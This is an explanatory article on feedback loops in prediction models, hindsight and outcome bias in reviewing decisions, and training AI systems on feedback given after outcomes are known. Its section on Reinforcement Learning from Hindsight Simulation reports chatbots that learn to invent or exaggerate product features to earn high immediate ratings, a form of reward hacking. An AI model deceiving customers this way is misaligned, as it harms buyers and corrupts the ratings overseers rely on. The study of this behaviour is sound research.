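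The opposite loop, in which a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts, is harder to notice. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the illustrative case of a patient with severe lung failure and a predicted survival chance of 9%. The hospital reserves a machine that oxygenates the blood for patients with a chance of at least 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. The death counts as a correct prediction, and retraining lowers the estimate for the next such patient even further. Routine accuracy checks would not flag this problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes models of this kind, which stay accurate after deployment even though their use harms patients.

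Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, they recorded a death. The false-alarm rate started at 20% and kept rising as they updated the model, while the AUROC of a simple version of the model hardly changed. A model trained on the first two years of data and never updated eventually outperformed one retrained every year. The simulation is a worst case because it assumes that doctors always follow the model and that acting on a false alarm is always fatal. The false-alarm rate generally rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes overruled the model. The most effective fix they tried was to discard every new case that the model had flagged.

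### Letting through a random share

The bank can learn about refused applicants by lending to a few of them at random. Suppose its model approves 6,000 of 10,000 applications and refuses the other 4,000. A lottery gives each refused applicant a 5% chance of receiving the loan anyway, and 200 of them win. Later, 240 of the approved applicants and 30 of the lottery winners default.

Each winner represents 20 refused applicants, because 1/0.05 = 20. The 30 defaults therefore stand for 600 among the 4,000, and the bank estimates that lending to everyone would have led to 840 defaults, or 8.4%. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that the outcome becomes visible:

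estimate = (1/n) × Σ (oᵢ / pᵢ) × yᵢ

Here n is the number of cases, yᵢ is the outcome of case i (1 for a default), pᵢ is its propensity, and oᵢ is 1 if the bank sees the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Approved applicants have a propensity of 1 and count once. Since oᵢ equals pᵢ on average, the estimate is correct on average.

A single estimate can still be far off, because one more default among the winners adds 20 to the total. The variance of the estimated number of defaults is Σ yᵢ² × (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, or 600 × 19 = 11,400, so the standard error is about 107. The 95% confidence interval for the refused applicants runs from roughly 390 to 810 defaults, so the bank can't tell whether they default at a rate of 10% or 20%. Raising the lottery's chance to 20% would reduce the standard error to about 49, but the bank would take on about 120 defaults instead of 30.

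Doubly robust estimation reduces this noise by starting from a prediction for every case, then using the visible outcomes to correct it:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [mᵢ + (oᵢ / pᵢ) × (yᵢ − mᵢ)]

where mᵢ is the predicted outcome. Suppose a separate model predicts 480 defaults among the 4,000 refused applicants and 26 among the 200 winners, who happened to be slightly riskier than average. Thirty winners defaulted, four more than predicted. Those four count twenty times each, so the estimate is 480 + 80 = 560. The simpler method gave 600 because it took no account of the unlucky draw.

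The method is called "doubly robust" because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. A bank that runs its own lottery knows the propensities, so it needs the predictions only to reduce noise, and they may not reduce it much. Even if the predictions correctly divided the refused applicants into 1,000 with a 42% risk and 3,000 with a 6% risk, the standard error would fall only from 107 to about 89.

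Both methods can be used for off-policy estimation, which uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed. They weight each recorded action by its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. This can work for a choice between approving and refusing, but it works badly for long written answers because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 1.05 times as likely, the answer gets a weight of about 17,000, and a few such answers determine the estimate.

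The medical equivalent of the lottery is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the model's predictions are withheld. This shows what happens without the model, but those patients lose whatever benefit it brings. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) describes a trade-off in choosing the group's size, because a smaller group exposes fewer patients to this loss but makes the predictions less accurate. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomised predictions, since two similar patients might get different ones.

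*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) accepts the difficulty but argues that, without a suitable causal model, a hold-out set may be the only workable way to update some risk scores. The dilemma is worst when the patients who would suffer most without a score would also suffer most from an inaccurate one. Randomising whole groups, such as clinics, at least gives patients the same care as others around them. Asking for volunteers avoids some of the ethical problems, but volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the updated score. The choice is easier for a bank, because a lottery costs the bank some money but gives the winners a loan they asked for.

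### When no repair works

Without a lottery, every refused applicant has a propensity of zero, and no weight can make up for outcomes that the bank never sees. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that this is common, because people whom every decision-maker would refuse never appear among the visible outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single estimate by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of being visible and that the recorded information accounts for which cases are visible. If the bank assumes nothing about the 4,000 refused applicants, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted, so the default rate from lending to everyone could be anywhere from 2.4% to 42.4%.

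Differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace a lottery. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. An algorithm chooses more of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare how many of the defendants released by each fail to appear in court. The method requires judges to receive similar cases, and it can't measure outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

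Weighting can also fail when the reasons for a decision are missing from the data. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based on the true probabilities of testing stopped the model's rankings from reversing, but weights based only on the model's inputs did not. This is less of a problem with AI agents, because a complete transcript contains everything the agent had available. The bank can also run the same case a hundred times to estimate how often its agent would refuse. But if the agent refuses every time, the estimated propensity to approve is again zero.

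Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes took one to three days to appear for a model that predicted transfers to intensive care, and two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnoses. A loan can take years to go bad, and by then the bank may have replaced the model twice. In the meantime, reviewers can watch for missing or late inputs. In Kopanitsa's data, these changed before or alongside performance, but reviewers can detect only some faults this way.

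Other harms are spread too thinly for anyone to report. If a chatbot steers thousands of customers towards a slightly more expensive loan, no single conversation looks like an incident. The bank could detect the effect by comparing randomly chosen groups of customers, if it thought to measure what they paid. The open problems in monitoring that Rao and colleagues list include measures of benefit to people and feedback loops between people and AI.

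A lottery does not help when users never learn that they were misled. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a housing benefit, and they never apply. No office has a record of the missing payment. Other users cannot see whether an agent did the task they gave it. Developers can simulate the missing outcome, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation. A reviewer who knows the eligibility rules could still find the chatbot's error by reading the transcript, without knowing the outcome.

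## How does knowing the outcome distort judgement of a decision?

Learning the outcome can make a review less accurate. If the bank's agent refuses two refunds on equally weak evidence and one of the customers later turns out to be right, a reviewer who knows this will tend to rate that refusal lower than the other.

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), gives a medical example. A doctor examines an X-ray and misses a tumour that the naked eye can't see. A later X-ray shows the tumour clearly, and a second doctor testifies in court that the first should have spotted it on the earlier image. The later X-ray is a good guide to treating the patient now, but the first doctor didn't have it. In many countries, courts may legally judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time.

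### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the founding experiments. Students in Israel read short descriptions of real events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

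Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more people's estimates changed when they were told it had happened, which is a concern for anyone reviewing an AI agent's rare failures.

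The rise is not necessarily a mistake, because learning how one event ended can teach people something about similar events. Fischhoff therefore told two more groups of students an outcome and asked them questions whose answers it should not have affected. One group had to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. The other group had to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and they overshot by 8.7 points.

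Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who read of a British victory rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.1 among those who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.3 among those who read of neither. Similarly, a reviewer at the bank who knows that the customer was right could mistake a vague remark in the transcript, such as "I thought I'd sorted this out in March", for a warning that the agent should have followed up.

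People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. When they recalled their estimates weeks or months later, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and understated those for events that had not.

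Attempts to replicate the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The bias is well established, since researchers have also found it in medical diagnosis, auditing and judgements of legal liability. But its size seems to vary, so the 10.8 points are a poor guide to how much it will distort a particular reviewer's judgement.

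### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias can distort judgement of a decision indirectly, by making a failure look likely in retrospect, so that the person who risked it looks careless. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) looked for a direct effect by telling people the probabilities, so that the outcome gave them no further relevant information.

In their first experiment, 20 students judged a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they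 read that the man had died. Over the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, successes scored 0.70 higher.

The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four said they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had given higher average ratings to decisions that had turned out well.

A student might still have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can have inside knowledge. In one case, a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of a bet he declined also affected their ratings. When he took the $200, they rated the choice at 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would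 have won.

The effect was smaller in a later set of medical cases, where the researchers counted only the ratings of people who agreed that a decision's outcome was irrelevant to its quality. Good outcomes raised those ratings by 2.9 points on the same 60-point scale.

Larger studies have confirmed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people, this time preventing them from comparing the two versions of a case, and again found that people rated decisions higher when the outcome was good. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans about the heart operation. On a similar seven-point scale, people who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision 1.66 on average, while those who read that the patient had died rated it 0.88. When the same people answered again about four weeks later,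 the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

The two groups in this survey judged slightly different decisions. The successful operation carried an 8% risk of death and the fatal one only 2%, so the fatal operation was the better choice beforehand. The gap of 0.78 points therefore probably understates the bias.

Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgement. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the severity of the harm. When they changed it from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Some of that fall could be reasonable, since a case file never contains everything the anaesthesiologist saw, and severe harm may be a sign of carelessness that the file does not mention.

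### How much should an outcome change the verdict?

Suppose a reviewer at the bank knows only whether a decision turned out well. Good decisions succeed 92% of the time and poor ones 70%, and the reviewer starts out thinking that the two kinds are equally common. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the decision was good:

P(good | failure) = (0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 21%

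A success raises the probability that the decision was good only from 50% to 57%, because poor decisions usually succeed too. It takes about five successes to cancel out one failure. If the reviewer instead starts with good reason to think that 95% of the agent's decisions are good, one failure lowers the probability to 84%, so the decision was still probably good.

The outcome is useful here because it hints at facts the reviewer can't see, such as whether the agent opened the attachment. Baron and Hershey point out that this justification disappears when the reviewer knows everything that the decision-maker knew. If I stands for that information, then

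P(good | I, outcome) = P(good | I)

and the outcome should change nothing. Outcome bias is the part of a reviewer's change of mind that goes beyond what the evidence supports:

outcome bias = actual change − justified change

For example, if the reviewer without a transcript lowers the probability from 50% to 10% after a failure, 29 of the 40 percentage points are justified and 11 are bias. For a reviewer who already knew all the relevant facts and their probabilities, all 40 points would be bias.

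A reviewer with an AI agent's complete transcript comes close to this second case, but may not have taken it all in. If the reviewer only skimmed a long transcript, learning of a bad outcome is a good reason to reread it. The reviewer should lower the grade only if the second reading reveals a fault in the agent's work, such as an attachment it never opened.

The bank can also learn about the odds from outcomes. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. Someone who knows nothing about the deck can learn how many red cards it holds, but someone who already knows it is an ordinary deck learns nothing from the draws. If a run of wrong refusals shows that merchants' records are unreliable, the bank should change its rules for future disputes, but the earlier refusals were still reasonable if nobody could have known about the problem.

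### Do language models have the same biases?

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests on 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. Newer models have given a different result.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) adapted Fischhoff's method to 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. The models first estimated how likely each consequence was. In separate conversations, they learned that one consequence had happened and were asked to set this aside and estimate its probability from the situation alone. A model with hindsight bias would give a higher estimate after learning the outcome. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly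 lower estimates on average. Allowing for sampling error, the smallest plausible drop ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

It isn't clear why the estimates fell. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang notes that these situations may also have been in their training data, or that the wording of the second question may have affected the estimates. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates at its higher setting were 0.9 points higher.

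These results are encouraging, but estimating the chance of an everyday event is much easier than grading an agent's decision from a long transcript. Toubia and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring outcome bias. They gave GPT-4.1 mini each participant's answers to other questions and had it answer the heart operation question as that person. The simulated participants all called the decision correct, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the version where the patient lived and the one where the patient died.

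This doesn't show that a model reviewer would be immune. The simulated ratings were all near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. The model's answers may also have reflected more trust in doctors than people have. In another question, about 45% of the human participants refused a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that protected against a flu with a 10% risk, but only 4% of the simulated participants did.

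In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) studied whether a model can ignore what it knows. They used race and gender, which are easier to remove from a prompt than most information. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt did not mention the person's race or gender.

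GPT-4.1's ordinary answers differed from its blind ones by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Average distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no further instruction | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced the average favouritism between groups but moved individual answers further from what the model would have said without the information. Jhang's small average shifts could hide similar errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

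The successful method was to ask a fresh copy of the model that had never seen the information. When Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 and Qwen the blind copy's answer, both usually adopted it, and their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group. In a second test, about disputes in which the user was one of the parties, the models also usually followed the blind copy, but more often when it sided with the user.

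Neither test involved outcomes, and both models are older than those in Jhang's study. Still, the bank can easily apply the method by having one copy of its reviewer grade the transcript without the merchant's confirmation, instead of giving the reviewer everything and telling it to ignore how the case ended.

### When the model already knows the result

Leaving the outcome out of the prompt does not help if the model learned it during training. This is a problem for tests that ask a model to "forecast" past events. Researchers like such tests because they can score the answers immediately, but the training data may include news reports of what happened next.

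Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to check for this. They gave the model Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The model's recall score is the total probability it assigns to "up" and "down". Because the prompt contains no news, a high score suggests that the model has memorised something about that day, or at least answers as if it has.

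Kodak is an extreme case. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, stock symbol and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at 99.99%. If a researcher then shows the model the original headline and it predicts a rise, the correct answer is little evidence that it can interpret news.

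To find out whether such memories affect forecasts in general, Gao and colleagues fitted the equation

result = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall) + error

If d is positive, the forecasts are more accurate where the model remembers more, which is a sign that the results have leaked. When the recall score rose by one standard deviation, the link between forecast and result strengthened by about a third for share prices forecast from headlines, and by about 12% for companies' investment forecast from calls with investors.

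The model's training data ended in December 2023. For later dates, the recall score dropped almost to zero and d was no longer statistically significant. The drop in recall is stronger evidence than the loss of significance, because the period after the cutoff was short and a real effect could have gone undetected.

The safest way to test forecasts is therefore to use events that happened after the training data ends. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither removing names nor telling the model to respect a historical date stopped it from recalling what happened later. A private refund dispute is much less likely to appear in training data than Kodak's share price. But if the bank trains its reviewer on old case files that include the outcomes, the bank can no longer use those cases for a blind test.

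### Ways to reduce the bias

The most reliable remedy is to withhold the outcome until the reviewer has graded the decision. Deleting the outcome from the case file is not enough if the bank reviews only cases that led to complaints, because reviewers can then guess how each one ended. The bank needs to include cases that nobody complained about. Models also make mistakes when they remove information. When GPT-4.1 was meant to ignore a person's gender and wrote a prompt for a copy of itself that wasn't supposed to know it, it left in gendered pronouns a third of the time.

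Hiding the outcome permanently would waste evidence, because the merchant's confirmation might lead a reviewer to an attachment that everyone had missed. The bank can keep this benefit by reviewing in two stages. The reviewer first grades the transcript without knowing the outcome and submits the grade. The reviewer then learns how the case ended and may change the grade only by citing something in the transcript that they missed the first time.

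Baron and Hershey's first experiment, in which each student rated both versions of a case with other cases in between, gives some indirect support for this. The students gave the two versions equal ratings in 46% of pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. An early grade may therefore protect against the outcome's influence. But the experiment did not test two-stage review, and a reviewer who wants to look consistent may also stick to a first grade that was wrong. Model reviewers also tend to give scores close to earlier ones, so it may be better to run a model separately for each stage and compare the grades.

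Running a model several times also makes its bias easy to measure. The bank can give its reviewer the same transcript with no outcome, with an invented success and with an invented failure, and repeat this for a few hundred cases. Only the outcome changes, so it causes any consistent difference in the grades. If the reviewer rates 80% of refusals as sound without an outcome and 60% after a failure, the 20-point difference estimates its outcome bias, provided that the transcripts contain everything relevant.

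A written record helps because memory is unreliable, as the predictions about Nixon's trips showed. Before refusing a refund, the agent could log how likely it thinks the customer is to be right. The reviewer would then not have to guess how uncertain the case had looked, and the bank could check whether customers were right in about 5% of the refusals where the agent estimated 5%. However, an agent that failed to open an attachment could log a low estimate in good faith, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the estimate was reasonable.

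Another remedy is to consider how else the case could have ended. Roese and Vohs report that people show less hindsight bias when they think of alternative explanations for an outcome. The bias is usually stronger when a simple, coherent story explains what happened. Reviewers who look for the cause of a failure therefore risk finding an explanation so convincing that the failure seems inevitable. An agent that writes itself a lesson after an unlucky result runs the same risk. Reviewers can reduce this risk by grading the decision before they investigate the cause.

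It is less clear how to get this benefit from a model. Jhang tried asking for five weighted estimates instead of one, with mixed results. In one test, Jhang told the models an outcome and then asked how likely that same outcome was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 10.7 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. But a model can give five estimates of one number without explaining how the case could have ended differently, and that explanation seems to be what helps people.

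## Does feedback given after the outcome train better behaviour than immediate ratings?

Someone who rates an AI's answer before the outcome is known avoids hindsight bias, but the answer shapes what they expect to happen. Liang and colleagues tested whether models behave better when the rating comes later. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), trains on preferences in the usual way, except that the evaluator sees a simulation of what followed before judging.

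### Why immediate ratings reward false hopes

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about a cheap set. The catalogue doesn't list its resolution, and there is a 20% chance that it is 8K. A suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the shopper buys nothing. If it says the set is 8K, the shopper becomes 95% sure of this and buys it.

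At the end of the second conversation, the shopper expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and rates the chatbot accordingly. The purchase is actually worth 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 on average. The false answer therefore gets a higher immediate rating than the honest one, 0.90 against 0, but a lower average rating when ratings are based on results, −0.60 against 0.

Liang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "positive illusion". The model invents or exaggerates good features and leaves out bad ones, which is a form of reward hacking.

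In the formal version, the conversation ends at step k, and the person's utility is the sum of what happens over the next N steps:

U = Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ), for t from k to k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the person does, and r is how good the result is for that person. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The foresight value is the expected value of U under the person's beliefs after the conversation, and the hindsight value uses the simulator's beliefs instead.

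The simulator is a language model that predicts what follows from the person's choice. It has the facts about the products, but its prompt can leave out the chatbot's sales talk. The sales talk then affects the predicted outcome only through which television the shopper buys. That effect should remain, because bad advice does harm by causing bad purchases.

This is why even an imperfect simulator can help. If it wrongly puts the chance of 8K at 35%, the false answer scores −0.30, which is still worse than an honest answer, and the chatbot can't raise that score by changing its wording. But if the simulator puts the chance at 60%, the false answer scores 0.20 and training will favour it, so the chatbot can learn to exploit errors the simulator already makes. The evaluator also reads the conversation along with the outcome, so a charming manner may still earn points.

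### How much of the future does the evaluator need to see?

Some consequences come too late for any evaluator to see. Liang and colleagues put a limit on how much this matters when comparing two versions of an AI system. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the difference in utility over those steps is within this distance of the full difference:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The proof adds up the most that each unseen step can change the comparison, which is the range of possible rewards, r_max − r_min, multiplied by that step's discount. The discounts γ^(N+1), γ^(N+2) and so on sum to γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ).

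With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the two versions can differ by at most 10 in total. An evaluator who sees nothing beyond the conversation (N = 0) could be wrong by up to 9. This maximum error falls to about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. If consequences fade more slowly, 50 steps may be far too few. With γ = 0.99, the evaluator could still be wrong by about 60 out of 100 after 50 steps.

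A second result applies this to preferences. It assumes an evaluator who prefers the better of two interactions with probability σ(β × difference in value), where σ is the logistic curve used in reward models and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better one. If β and the true difference in value are both 1, an evaluator who saw the entire future would choose the better interaction 73% of the time. If the evaluator sees only 50 steps of that future and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the theorem guarantees a figure between 72% and 74%. If the evaluator sees none of it (N = 0), which is how Liang and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF, the theorem allows almost any figure from 0 to 100%.

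The limit at N = 0 is a worst case, so it doesn't prove that immediate ratings are usually wrong. The theorem assumes that the evaluator weighs a known outcome correctly, but people with outcome bias don't. It also doesn't cover errors in the simulation, which add to the error from unseen steps.

### The advice experiments

Liang and colleagues built three simulated settings in which a chatbot recommends products, restaurants or online courses. In each conversation, the customer chooses one of three options or none, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table with each option's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask.

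True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. If the purchase meets the requirement, true utility is the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowers utility.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons and used them for training with two methods, PPO and DPO. PPO uses a reward model, as basic RLHF does, while DPO skips it and directly makes the preferred answer in each stored pair more likely.

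The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting. Both scales run from −1 to 1. Simulated customers gave the ratings to the finished chatbots.

| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

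A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, yet they gave the chatbot nearly perfect ratings. When the feedback was immediate, PPO did more damage than DPO, probably because it keeps generating new answers, which gives it more chances to find ones that please the judge.

In the last row of the table, the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes. It was less accurate than the large model, but most of the benefit remained. This supports the argument that a simulator can be imperfect as long as the chatbot's words don't influence it.

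Still, 0.18 is a modest score on a scale where a customer who never bought anything would get 0 and one who always found the cheapest suitable product would get 1. Part of the shortfall may arise because the version of the simulation used for these results showed the judge only limited information, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and got what they needed, for a true utility of 770/950 = 0.81. The simulated outcome would not have revealed the cheaper model, so training would have done little to discourage the chatbot from leaving it out.

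Training also affected performance on other tasks. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations, then tested it on general benchmarks. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, its average accuracy on questions about invented facts was 44% before training, 43% after training with immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight feedback. The corresponding refusal rates for questions seeking private information were 62%, 58% and 71%. The model also did better with hindsight feedback on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some of the other gains were small. On HaluEval, another test of invented facts, hindsight training raised accuracy by one to four percentage points above the original model, while immediate feedback lowered it by one to seven.

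### Do people prefer the chatbot trained with hindsight?

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop in one of ten scenarios with the help of one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots. One chatbot was trained with immediate feedback and the other with hindsight feedback. Participants received a requirement for the item, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement and could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

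| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per chatbot, the difference of 0.05 in the first rating could easily be due to chance. A company that looked only at those ratings would think the two chatbots equally good, even though one was misleading its customers.

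An honest chatbot also made immediate ratings more useful for judging its advice. People who gave high ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight tended to have made better purchases, while ratings of the other chatbot had no significant relationship with how good the purchases were. But a company that went back to training on immediate ratings would again reward the chatbot for raising false hopes.

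This is good evidence that immediate ratings can train a chatbot to mislead people and that rating after the outcome is known can largely prevent it. How far the result extends is less certain. The chatbots date from 2023 and 2024 and were small for the time. The study with people covered only shopping, and the participants did not spend their own money. They learned the result within minutes, whereas a bad loan or a wrong diagnosis may take years to show.

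A language model also made all the training judgements. To check it, the researchers asked 30 people to compare two chatbots in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten. But with so few scenarios, a true agreement rate of 74% would still produce ten matches about one time in twenty. The check also seems to have covered preferences after a conversation, which are weak evidence of whether the model reacts to a bad outcome as a person would.

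The experiments also used a problem that suits the method. The simulator could check a table to see whether a television was 8K, and a reviewer with the same table could have spotted the false claim without a simulation. Hindsight should be most valuable when no one can check the advice directly but its results eventually become clear, as with a recommendation to refinance a house. A simulator is also most likely to be wrong in those cases.

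*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) tries this with slower and broader consequences. A language model writes out the events that a piece of advice might lead to in society, and this projection becomes feedback for retraining. The study reports substantially better advice, but it is a proof of concept, and people would find such a projection much harder to check than a television's resolution.

### Scoring forecasts against real events

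Training on real outcomes removes the doubt about the simulator. The clearest examples are in forecasting, where a model gives the probability of an event and training rewards it according to what happened. Most of these studies use the Brier score. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, this is the average of (o − p)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

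Suppose the bank's refund agent estimates a 30% chance that a customer is right. If the customer is right, the score is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and otherwise it is 0.3² = 0.09. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The second part is due to chance, so the agent can't change it. The first part is zero only when p = q, so the agent gets the best (lowest) average score by reporting the true probability. If the true chance is 30%, reporting 30% scores 0.21 on average, while reporting 0% scores 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

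Rewarding an agent only for being right does not penalise overconfidence. If customers are right in 30% of such cases, an agent that answers "the customer is wrong" is correct 70% of the time and gets the same reward whether it claims to be 51% or 100% sure. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point.

The Brier score for any single case still depends on luck. If the customer is right, a reckless estimate of 90% scores 0.01 and the sound estimate of 30% scores 0.49. But over ten such cases, if three of the customers are right, the sound estimate averages 0.21 and the reckless one 0.57. Scoring by outcomes rewards good decisions only when there are enough cases, which is why these studies need thousands of events.

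### What models learn from resolved events

Waiting for thousands of events would take months, so most researchers use past events instead. They choose events that happened after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the results. They give the model news from before the forecast date and score its answer at once.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights this way on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and on many more software-generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, using the combined answer from seven attempts. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model and one of the strongest of its time, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the bettors were still clearly better.

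Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) reported a larger gain in *Future-as-Label*. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 events, using the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome as the reward, also a proper scoring rule. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247, about the same as always answering 50%, to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many weights scored 0.211 without this training. Training also reduced the average gap between the smaller model's stated probabilities and how often events happened from 22 to 10 percentage points.

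In this study, a separate language model judged how each event had turned out. It read later news but not the forecasts, so a forecaster couldn't get a better score by writing a more persuasive explanation. The same separation protects the simulator in RLHS. Turtel and several co-authors on both studies work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generates such training questions, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

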